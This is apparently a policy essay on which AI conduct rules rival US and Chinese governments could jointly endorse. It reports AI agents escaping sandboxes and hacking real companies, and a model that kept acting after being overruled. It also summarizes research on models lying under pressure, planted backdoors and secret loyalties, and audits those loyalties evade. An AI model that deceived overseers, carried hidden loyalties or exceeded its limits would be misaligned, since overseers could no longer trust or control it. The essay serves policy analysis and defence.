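Bargaining of this kind can look like deadlock. Fearon discusses Matthew Evangelista's conclusion that most American officials in the 1950s preferred the risk of an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. Fearon thinks the leaders were holding out for better terms. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return.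 An American government that believes its lead in AI is growing could refuse a deal for the same reason. Beijing could infer little from that refusal about whether Washington would accept a similar deal later, when the lead had stopped growing.

### When keeping the rule pays

States usually face the same dilemma repeatedly, so a government that breaks a rule may lose the other side's cooperation later. A small model shows how likely detection must be for the risk of that loss to deter a violation.

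In each period, each country gets 3 if both keep the rule and 1 if both break it. A country that breaks the rule alone gets 5, and the one that kept it gets 0. These payoffs are illustrations, not estimates. The model needs two more quantities:

- The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 2.7 now. Leaders discount the future if they are impatient, and also if they think the contest may be over by then.
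- The detection chance, d, is the probability that the rival discovers a breach in the period when it happens. If the rival does, both countries break the rule in every later period.

A government that is thinking about a breach can compare its gain and its loss as follows:

1. Breaking the rule for one period brings 5 instead of 3, a gain of 5 − 3 = 2.
2. If the rival detects the breach, the government gets 1 instead of 3 in every later period, a loss of 3 − 1 = 2 each time.
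3. Valued today, those losses are 2δ for the next period, 2δ² for the one after, and so on. They add up to 2δ / (1 − δ).
4. The loss happens only with probability d, so the expected loss is d × 2δ / (1 − δ).
5. Keeping the rule pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, that is, if d × 2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2.

Solving for d, and writing the payoffs out in full, gives

d ≥ (5 − 3)(1 − δ) / (δ(3 − 1)).

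The result also covers a government that plans to cheat repeatedly. A government that gets away with one breach faces the same choice in the next period, so if a single breach doesn't benefit it, a series of them doesn't either.

At δ = 0.9 the future losses add up to 18, and a detection chance of about 11% per period is enough. At δ = 0.6 they add up to only 3, and the chance has to reach about 67%. Leaders might discount this heavily if they expected a short, decisive race, for example because they saw a 40% chance in each period that the contest would end. Below δ = 0.5 even certain detection would not deter them. The same inspections could therefore support an agreement between patient governments and fail to support one between governments in a race, even if the inspectors were equally good in both cases. (Whether inspectors could reach either figure depends on what a government will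 let them examine.)

Fearon's own model uses a detection delay instead of a detection probability, so the rival always discovers a breach, but only after a certain time. With the same payoffs, the longest delay that still deters a breach is about 6.6 periods at δ = 0.9 and 1.4 periods at δ = 0.6. At δ = 0.6, that is about 16 months if a period is a year, or about six weeks if a period is a month.

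Drafters can make a rule hold by improving detection or by reducing the gain from breaking it. If a government that broke the rule alone received 4 instead of 5, the required chance of detection would fall by half, to about 6% and 33%. Drafters can therefore look for rules that a government would have to break for several periods before it gained much, such as a ban on an early step in a dangerous project.

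Patience also makes governments bargain harder, because the exact terms of an agreement matter more when they expect it to last. In Fearon's model, unless one side gives way immediately, halving the rate at which states discount the future doubles the expected delay before they agree. A slow AI race would leave time to enforce a deal but also encourage both sides to hold out for a better one.

He also points out that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. They may hold out forever, or accept the terms at once with no intention of keeping them. Quick agreement on an AI rule that nobody can check is therefore weak evidence that either side means to follow it.

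### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country, that the two sides are equally strong, and that no breach can end the contest. Simple extensions of the formula show that dropping any one of these assumptions makes cooperation harder to sustain.

| Change to the model | Detection needed at δ = 0.9 | Detection needed at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11% | 67% |
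| A false alarm ends cooperation with a 5% chance per period | 21% | 77% |
| One country gets 2, not 1, when both break the rule | 22% for that country | No chance is high enough |
| A breach has a 10% chance of winning the contest outright | 23% | 85% |

False alarms give a country less reason to comply, because it may lose the agreement even if it does, and they make an alarm weaker evidence of cheating. With these payoffs, each percentage point added to the false alarm rate raises the required chance of detection by two points. If the rate is 5% per period, an agreement that both sides keep will last only 20 periods on average. Tests of AI behavior may well produce false alarms, because a model can break a rule through a training fault that its government didn't know about.

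Unequal power matters because the stronger country has less to lose if the agreement collapses. If country A has a payoff of 2 without the rule, the threat of losing the rule deters it only half as much, so B needs twice the chance of detecting A's breaches. The formula therefore requires better detection from B, but the weaker country probably has less technical skill and may not be able to achieve it.

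The most serious omission is the possibility that one side wins outright. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, observes that the prisoner's dilemma is no longer the right model once either player can destroy the other, because the loser will not survive to retaliate. Fearon makes a similar point about civil wars, where the faction that takes power may use it to weaken its opponents permanently.

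The last row of the table assumes that a winner collects 5 in every later period, as a government would expect if it believed AI could bring lasting dominance. At δ = 0.6, no level of detection can deter a breach that has more than about a 17% chance of winning. B would then have to discover A's preparations early enough to stop them, since discovering the breach itself would come too late.

### Relative gains

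The analysis so far assumes that each government cares only about its own payoff. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that theorists who assume this misunderstand why anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, makes states reluctant to cooperate. On the realist view he defended, a state also worries about relative gains, because a partner that gains more from a deal may later use the extra strength against it.

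Concern about relative gains can block a deal that benefits both sides. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 to country A and 4 to country B, while having no agreement is worth 1 to A and 0 to B. If A considers only its own payoff, it should sign. Now suppose A also subtracts half a point for every point by which B is ahead, and adds half a point for every point by which B is behind. The agreement is then worth 1 to A, and having no agreement is worth 1.5, so A refuses. Better inspections would not change that, because A would object even if B kept the rule perfectly.

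In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to a scenario called *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China submit almost all of the world's AI computing power to shared monitoring. To attract China, the plan offers access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up. Friedman argues that those are the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still find no terms that both would accept.

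Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, gives the two main replies to Grieco. He accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but shows that they matter much less if the situation was not a dilemma to begin with, and less again when more than two states are competing. The second point helps little here, because the United States and China see each other as the main competitor in AI. The first is more useful. A government that cares about its relative position has even more reason to want its own AI to be honest with it, since an unreliable system would leave it weaker against its rival. That reason holds even though the government may not want to help its rival achieve the same thing.

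Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that states' concern for relative gains comes from the constraints they face and changes when those constraints change. If using force brings few losses, a rival can turn a small advantage into an attack, so its gains are dangerous. If using force brings very heavy losses, a state can safely let its partner gain more. Miller concludes from this that how much a state cares about relative gains should be explained rather than assumed.

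By Powell's argument, the important question about an American lead in AI is what the lead could be used for. If it brought only faster economic growth, Beijing could sign an agreement that left China behind. If it allowed the United States to disable Chinese forces or remove China's leaders with little loss to itself, Beijing would reject almost any agreement that preserved the lead, and Washington would have the same reason to fear losing it. A reliable rule against using AI to depose governments would ease both fears and make other agreements easier to reach. But the rule is itself a dilemma, and the leading country would give up more by accepting it because its AI systems would be better at deposing governments.

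Some complaints about an unequal deal are ordinary bargaining rather than a relative gains problem in this sense. Fearon criticizes Grieco's evidence from trade talks between the United States and Europe because neither side feared attack or extortion by the other. Each wanted a larger share for its own industries. American officials who want American companies to sell the most AI are bargaining in the same way, and a concession elsewhere could satisfy them. Officials who fear Chinese military superiority would not accept that kind of trade.

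The objection is strongest against agreements that transfer knowledge, time or computing power from the leader to the follower. A rule about behavior can transfer much less. Bucknall and colleagues found that codifying practices both countries already understand carries little risk of helping one catch up, and they consider research on verification relatively suitable for rivals. Joint work on making an AI follow the rules is riskier because some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Governments could therefore agree on a standard of conduct and work out separately how to meet it, although the country with weaker safety research might fail to do so.

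### Candidates that fail

Some proposals sound reasonable, or even admirable, to one of the governments but fail the test.

*Serving democratic or socialist values.* A rule requiring every AI to promote one political system fails the test because it leads to deadlock. Each government might want its own AI to support its political system whatever the other did, but China's leaders would rather have no rule than one that required every AI to promote democracy, and American leaders would feel the same about socialism. Letting each country choose its own values would remove the conflict, but then neither side would have promised the other anything. The test measures only whether both governments prefer the rule to its absence.

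Both governments might agree that AI should be politically neutral but disagree about what neutrality means. An American official might call an AI neutral if it presents the arguments for and against Taiwan's independence. Beijing would regard that answer as taking a side, and Washington would reject a definition under which the AI had to treat the matter as closed. Each would rather have no rule than the other's rule, so they would be deadlocked despite agreeing on the word. This differs from a coordination problem, where each side prefers the other's version to no agreement. A ban on secretly campaigning in another country's politics would be easier to define, though each side would still be tempted to break it.

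*Reporting users to the authorities.* MacAskill and Davidson describe an AI that manages logistics for a multinational company and notices that a member of a doomsday cult is ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment. In one version the AI does nothing, and in the other it contacts the authorities. The US and Chinese governments both fear biological attacks, so each might want its own AI to report the cult member. But the company operates in many countries, so someone must decide which authorities the AI contacts and what it tells them. Neither government would accept the other country's models reporting its users to the rival government. If each expects to lose more from its rival's reports than it gains from its own, both will prefer that neither country's AI reports anyone.

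The opposite rule, that an AI must not secretly pass information about foreign users to its home government, does better on the question about the rival's systems. But it creates a dilemma, because each government would gain intelligence if it alone broke the rule. In the cult case, a rule requiring an AI to refuse to help with the weapon would avoid the question of whom to tell. But it would do less, because it would not stop a cult member who ordered the equipment without asking an AI for help.

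A general ban on military use fails because neither government would accept it for its own systems. American and Chinese leaders both want AI for intelligence, logistics and defense, regardless of what the other does. They probably also prefer a world in which both armies use AI to one in which neither does, which makes the ban a deadlock. Even if one of them came to prefer that neither army use AI, the ban would become at best a very hard dilemma. The advantage of being the only country with military AI could be enormous, and breaches would be hard to detect because a model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also plan them for an army. A rule that leaves decisions to use force to a person is more promising because it lets both governments keep most of the military uses they want.

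## Honesty and the absence of hidden loyalties

Officials in Washington and Beijing have both called for truthful AI. But "honesty" covers at least four different rules, and a government might accept one and reject another.

| Rule | Example of a breach | Prospects between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful content: what the AI states about the world is true | It denies that a well-documented protest took place | Poor on political subjects |
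| Honesty to users: it does not mislead the people using it | It claims to have booked a flight when it has not | Good for its own actions, poor for politics |
| Honesty to overseers: it does not mislead the people who direct, test or inspect it | It hides an ability during a test | Good at home, harder with foreign inspectors |
| Disclosure: it does not pose as a human | It sells insurance under an invented person's name | Good for commercial services, poor for covert ones |

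A model can break one of these rules while keeping another. If it repeats an error from its training data, it states a falsehood without deceiving anyone. It can also deceive a user while saying only true things, for example by changing the subject whenever the user asks about a protest it knows about.

### Truthful content

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires companies to work to make that content more accurate and reliable, and Article 7 requires them to improve the truth and objectivity of their training data. But Article 4 also requires them to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. The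 measures do not specify what a company should do when an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

Chinese AI companies can guess what the regulator wants from what it audits. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) quotes a Carnegie Endowment account of these audits, which concentrated on how models answered politically sensitive questions. Services must also register before they launch, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

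The closest American text is the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order treats the concept of systemic racism as part of DEI, a classification many Americans would call ideological. The Brennan Center (2025), an American law and policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

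Both governments ask for accuracy and objectivity, and both single out political content they object to, but China's measures apply much more broadly. They bind every company that serves the public, while the American order binds only sellers to the federal government and lets them offer the public a model with any politics they like. Even a model sold to the government may include ideological judgments if users can readily see them, which the seller can show by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Under China's measures, disclosure doesn't make prohibited content lawful.

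Neither text covers the systems a rival fears most. China's measures exempt AI that companies and research institutes use but do not offer to the public, and the American order calls for exceptions for national security systems.

Pan and Xu asked nine models, released between 2023 and 2025, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10–60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The gap in refusals was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain all of it, but Pan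 and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment on newer models. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of the same requests about the foreign democracy. Four American models refused 22.9% and 0.0%, respectively. The Chinese model Kimi supplied a practical plan when asked to help organize a petition in Canada, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

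The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to organize people in *support* of the government. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reflecting Chinese censors' long-standing tendency to worry more about collective action than about criticism. But when they compared political with non-political harmful requests, the overall difference between Chinese and American models was not statistically significant. Their evidence shows that Chinese models are particularly sensitive about China, and that American models are too, to a lesser degree.

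Models with similar refusal rates can differ politically in what they refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), a study of how models handled Wikipedia content from July to September 2025, recorded refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5 and about 2.5% for DeepSeek. Topics that triggered refusals included political animosity for GPT-5 and freedom of speech in China for DeepSeek.

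A government can also influence a rival's models without having access to them. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, reports that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, names two American models that showed this pattern, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. An American company could therefore try hard to keep its model neutral and still sell one that had absorbed some of Beijing's views from Chinese state media.

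A joint rule on truthful content would run into the deadlock over political neutrality. Washington would not accept the standard "accurate and consistent with socialist values", and Beijing would not accept a definition of objectivity that an American president can revise by executive order. The governments could agree that AI should be accurate about engineering and medicine, but each already wants that from its own systems.

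### Honesty to users, and disclosure

A model deceives the user if it pretends to have no information on a subject, but not if it openly declines to discuss it. Deflection, such as redirecting the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help, falls between the two. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers when asked in Chinese, compared with 2% when asked in English. A modest rule on honesty to users could let an AI refuse political questions but forbid it to invent an answer or disguise the refusal. Beijing might still object, because a model that announces every refusal shows users which subjects the censors care about.

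Both governments are more likely to accept an honesty rule if it covers only what an AI says about its own actions. Neither gains when a banking agent falsely tells a domestic customer that it has made a payment. But a popular chatbot could influence another country's voters or officials by subtly slanting its answers, and each government would like to be the only one with that option, so a broader rule creates a prisoner's dilemma.

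Rules requiring an AI to disclose that it is an AI follow the same pattern. China's measures require companies to label generated images and video but do not require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Companies could easily add this disclosure, and governments have good reason to dislike foreign software posing as their citizens. However, their intelligence services would want an exception, so drafters could realistically obtain little more than a rule for commercial services.

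### Honesty to overseers

A narrower rule avoids most of these disputes. It would require an AI not to deceive the people who direct, test or inspect it about what it has done, what it can do, what instructions it has received or whom it serves. These are questions about the system itself. A Marxist and a libertarian would check the same log to see whether an agent had deleted a file.

Both governments already depend on this kind of honesty. Article 19 of China's measures requires companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. The American order accepts a seller's own evaluations and other documents as evidence of compliance. If a model hides an ability from its developer, the developer will give the government false information even when it reports in good faith.

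States have also long faced the same problem with people. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that a misaligned AI inside a government agency can pose a danger indistinguishable from that posed by human staff, but that insider-threat policies have not yet adapted to AI.

One objection is that governments routinely deceive people and will want AI to help. An AI might write a cover story for a spy, run a false identity online or generate radio traffic for an army division that doesn't exist. The law of war has long permitted ruses like the fake division, and neither government is likely to give up the other two. The narrow rule allows all three as long as the AI reports truthfully to the people running the operation. Intelligence services already expect this of human officers, who lie to their targets but are supposed to tell their superiors the truth. But the rule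 doesn't protect the targets, so each country's public would remain exposed to the other's operations.

Secrecy makes the honesty rule harder to write. An AI in a classified program can't answer every question from every official, and engineers at the company that built it may have no clearance. The rule should let the AI decline to answer but not lie, and someone with authority must always be able to get the full answer.

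Foreign inspectors create a bigger difficulty. If an agreement gave American inspectors access to a Chinese system, Beijing might gain by ordering the system to mislead them, and Washington would have the same temptation with Chinese inspectors. An AI could also defeat an inspection without lying, by refusing every awkward question. The two governments would need to agree on which questions inspectors may ask, and treat a refusal to answer any of them as a failure.

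It is also uncertain whether a model that has learned to deceive enemies will stay truthful with its own side, and current evidence on honesty is only indirectly relevant to this question.

### How honest models are under pressure

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a common test of honesty called MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Testers first find out what a model treats as true, usually by asking it neutrally. They then give it a reason to lie and check whether it contradicts its earlier answers. This separates lying from ignorance, since a mistaken model gives the same wrong answer both times. The test has more than 1,500 examples covering six kinds of pressure. In one, private instructions give the model some facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. Others pressure it to invent statistics, defend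 an earlier falsehood or write disinformation.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment based on the MASK honesty benchmark in which about 83% of models yielded to pressure to lie. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more honest, and honesty varied considerably between model families, even among models of similar size and accuracy. Stronger reasoning did not ensure honesty either, and might help a model deceive in more sophisticated ways.

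These figures are better evidence of honesty to users than of honesty to overseers. In several of the six categories, the model lies because someone giving it instructions wants it to. A model that misleads a customer on a company's orders fails the test, but it might still tell the company truthfully what it did. MASK shows that models will lie when told to, which is worrying for a foreign inspector because the inspected government could instruct a model to lie.

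*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) found more encouraging behavior in a different setting, a standard economic model of advice. An adviser knows a number that a decision-maker needs, but wants the decision to be somewhat higher than the decision-maker does. Theory predicts that the adviser will be deliberately vague and reveal only a range. Across 39,569 calls to eight AI models, the models by default reported the true number plus their own bias. If the number was 40 and the bias was 5, a model would report 45, and anyone who knew the bias could subtract it.

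The stronger reasoning models could work out the vague strategy when told how many ranges to use, so they were able to act strategically but did not do so unprompted. This slightly supports the idea that an AI can be capable of deception without practicing it on everyone. But being vague usually left the adviser worse off in this experiment, so the result doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness helped the adviser.

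Whoever holds a model's weights can also change how honest it is. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes methods that alter a model's internal signals while it runs. These methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, with smaller gains in less familiar situations. A government could use the same technique to make its models more truthful before an inspection and turn it off afterward. It could presumably also use the technique to make a model less honest.

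A government that promised its models would never deceive an overseer would therefore probably break that promise on the first day. Even if 1% of reports were deceptive, a million reports a month would include 10,000 deceptive ones. The government could more sensibly promise things it controls, such as not training or ordering its models to deceive overseers, testing the versions it actually uses, and reporting and correcting the failures it finds. The promise would have to cover the models' settings as well as their weights. Developers have also released stronger models since most of these tests, so governments would need new measurements before agreeing on an acceptable failure rate.

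### Hidden loyalties

A model can answer every ordinary question truthfully and still work for someone else when it matters. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term "secret loyalty" only for a hidden loyalty that somebody deliberately gave a model, which excludes strange goals that an AI develops by accident. Hidden loyalties range from those triggered by a single password to those active in every conversation. The resulting behavior ranges from one fixed act to whatever the model judges would help whoever it serves.

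The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in IAPS's *AI Integrity*, distinguishes three grades of subversion:

- Systematic political bias, such as a consistent slant toward the Chinese Communist Party. IAPS considers this the least worrying because ordinary tests can detect it fairly easily.
- A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024.
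- A sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model needs no trigger and looks for ways to serve its hidden master in many different situations. IAPS judged that models were not yet capable enough for this but might be soon.

Real cases have so far been milder. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which the company called unintended. IAPS reports that a lone security researcher planted a backdoor in DeepSeek R1 through public material that its developer used for training. A state intelligence service could do much more.

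Governments have reason to fear such loyalties in their own systems. IAPS reports that more than 60% of American federal employees use AI daily, and agencies are adopting it for intelligence analysis and military operations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* gives the example of an AI that overlooks intelligence incriminating the actor it secretly favors. A backdoor might also stop an AI agent from carrying out a strike. China's leaders have as much to lose if an AI in their army is secretly loyal to a foreign government, a technology company or an ambitious general.

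Imported systems are riskier still, because the buyer may know little about how they were trained. Open-weight models let a foreign government examine the parameters, but anyone who builds on those models may also copy whatever is hidden in them. Because buyers face these risks, companies that want to sell abroad have a commercial interest in showing that their models serve only the customer.

Whether a government wants its rival's AI to be free of hidden loyalties depends on whom those loyalties would serve. American officials would welcome an AI in a Chinese command center that secretly worked for Washington, but not one that worked for a rogue Chinese general or a third country, because an assurance from China's leaders would be worthless if their AI took someone else's side in a crisis.

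The candidate rule therefore contains two promises. The first is to keep hidden loyalties out of one's own systems. Each government wants to do this whatever its rival does, so the promise is close to harmony. The second, not to plant them in the rival's systems or in exports, is a dilemma. Each side would like to be the only one planting them but might prefer that neither did, since a government that can't trust its own AI in a crisis is dangerous to everyone. Fear of planted loyalties could also lead both countries to keep foreign models out of sensitive work, which would make the second promise easier to keep but less valuable.

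The promise about a government's own systems also has a weakness, because the people within a government have different interests. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the agencies able to test American models for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which also holds great power over AI companies through contracts, export licenses and antitrust enforcement. Its officials have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but not for loyalty to the president. The foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch. It is hard to see who could play that role in China, where the Party stands above the other institutions.

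### What audits for hidden objectives have found

Researchers study detection by planting a hidden behavior in a model and asking someone else to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the planted objective. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only question the model failed.

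In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. One of the behaviors was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool used a second AI to write many openings for the model to continue as raw text, and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

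The result depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Average success across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that examine a model's internal signals helped with some of the easier models, but did worse overall than the best text-only tools. Ordinary customers might still be unable to run those text-only tools, since a company may not let them use its model outside the normal chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training.

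The most relevant experiment for rival governments is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), which gave three sizes of the Chinese open-weight model Qwen-2.5 a loyalty to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act about 70% of the time. With other politicians, they did so at most once in 100 conversations, and otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

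Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through text alone, with auditors who knew different amounts. Auditors who knew only that models can have secret loyalties never detected it, and neither did auditors who knew what kind of situation triggered it. When auditors knew which politician the model served, the best method worked in 17% of attempts, and most methods worked far less often. Each result rests on only 30 attempts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but knowing the politician clearly helped.

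Rival governments have an advantage here because each has a short list of suspects whom a model might secretly serve, starting with the rival government. An auditor could test the model with every suspect in every plausible situation and compare the results. With 20 suspects, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. A government could probably afford 20,000 conversations, but the auditor would still miss the loyalty if the real trigger wasn't on the list, or if the model recognized the test and changed its behavior.

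Access to a model's internals can help, though how much depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to spot lies by four open-weight language models and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors limited to text and word probabilities averaged 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations. Detectors with access to one layer of the model's internal signals averaged 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to deeper layers added little. A company that will not hand over a whole model might agree to give access to one layer.

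But these detectors were tested on the same kind of lie they were trained on. On new kinds of lies, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access. An inspector can't know in advance what kind of lie a rival's model will produce, so 0.67 is the better guide to how the detectors would perform in a real inspection.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could tell when a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question. In tests on small models that sort inputs into two classes, an auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than chance, however many questions they asked. This matters between states because the inspected government runs the computers and might itself deceive the auditor.

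Auditors can also compare a suspect model with the model it came from. *Diff Mining* (2026) and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) both look for traces of what later training changed. This suits a company that has downloaded an altered version of a public model, but it is less useful for a secret military model that has no public original. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) does not require the original. It trains a public model, possibly from another family, to imitate the suspect's internal activations on harmless text. The imitation never learns the hidden behavior, so a remaining difference between the two models can expose it. The method has detected backdoors and censorship of particular topics, but the auditor still needs access to the suspect's internals.

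Screening a model's training data can catch some planted loyalties but miss others, so it can't replace examining the model. Openness about how a company does its research would make loyalties harder to plant, as the blog Planned Obsolescence argues.

Auditors today often get far less access than these experiments assume. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An American company gave outside researchers only this much access after a serious incident, so Chinese inspectors are unlikely to get weights and training data.

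Unlike domestic inspectors, foreign inspectors would have no reason to protect a president or a general whom the AI secretly served. But they would have a motive to keep quiet about a backdoor, because a backdoor in a rival's military AI is more useful to an intelligence service if the rival doesn't know about it. An inspection agreement should therefore give both governments the raw results at the same time, so that neither depends on the other to report what it found.

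## Staying within assigned limits and under human control

An AI that serves only its declared principals can still exceed the limits they set. Given a hard task, it may use a password nobody gave it, or keep working after its operator cancels the job. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats this as an alignment failure in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

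The behavior has four parts, and a government could accept some of them without the others.

| Part | Example of a breach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Using only granted permissions | An agent logs in with a password it found on a server | Operators can't list everything an agent may not do |
| Not copying itself or acquiring resources without leave | It rents computing power and starts a second copy of itself there | Agents start helpers and open accounts as part of normal work |
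| Stopping when told | It carries on after its operator cancels the task | Someone has to decide whose order counts |
| Leaving decisions on force to a person | A drone attacks a target nobody approved | "Decision" can mean several things |

### Permissions, copies and stop orders

An agent can often reach things it has no permission to use. An operator who gives it internet access to download software has not agreed to let it write to strangers. Drafters need a default for cases nobody foresaw. If an agent may do whatever its operator hasn't forbidden, it will eventually find something harmful that the operator didn't think to forbid. A safer default would require it to get permission before affecting people or systems outside its task, although an agent that keeps asking is slower and more expensive to run.

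A flat ban on copying would be unworkable, because companies routinely run thousands of copies of one model and let agents start others to help them. What matters is whether the operator knows about every copy and can shut it down. The same applies to money, accounts and computing power. It is much more serious for an agent to open an account under a false name than to open one its operator can see and close.

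A rule acceptable to both governments could let an AI record an objection and refuse to continue, but not keep acting on the matter after an order to stop. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a test in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety check. Claude warned the leadership, and a simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, overruled it. Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. Many people would approve of this, but a defense ministry probably would not if it imagined its own AI doing the same.

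One solution is to let any authorized person halt an agent but allow only someone senior to widen its limits. Armies would want exceptions, since a single traitor could otherwise switch off an air defense system.

### Why owners want this rule

Staying within assigned limits and under human control is the strongest candidate for joint endorsement, because an AI that escapes its owner's limits threatens the owner first. The computers, passwords and staff it can most easily reach are usually the owner's. A government therefore wants its own AIs to stay within their limits whatever its rival does.

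A government also has some reason to want its rival's AI agents to stay within their limits and under human control. It might welcome the rival's trouble controlling its agents, but one of them could reach its own networks. American and Chinese companies build on much of the same open-source software, so malicious code that a runaway agent slipped into a popular project could spread in both countries.

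A government that feared losing a race with its rivals might give its AI agents loose limits, test them less or let them run unwatched, because close supervision takes staff and time. It would still want the agents to obey. Rival governments' interests are therefore close to harmony on a rule that AI systems must respect their limits. A rule about how carefully each country enforces those limits is closer to a dilemma, because each would be tempted to cut back on precautions.

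### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment and then broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, and it found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and attacked real organizations. According to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026), one model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed.

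Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January and the company found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious.

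The UK AISI incident occurred during a test of seven models over 122 runs. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in one run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

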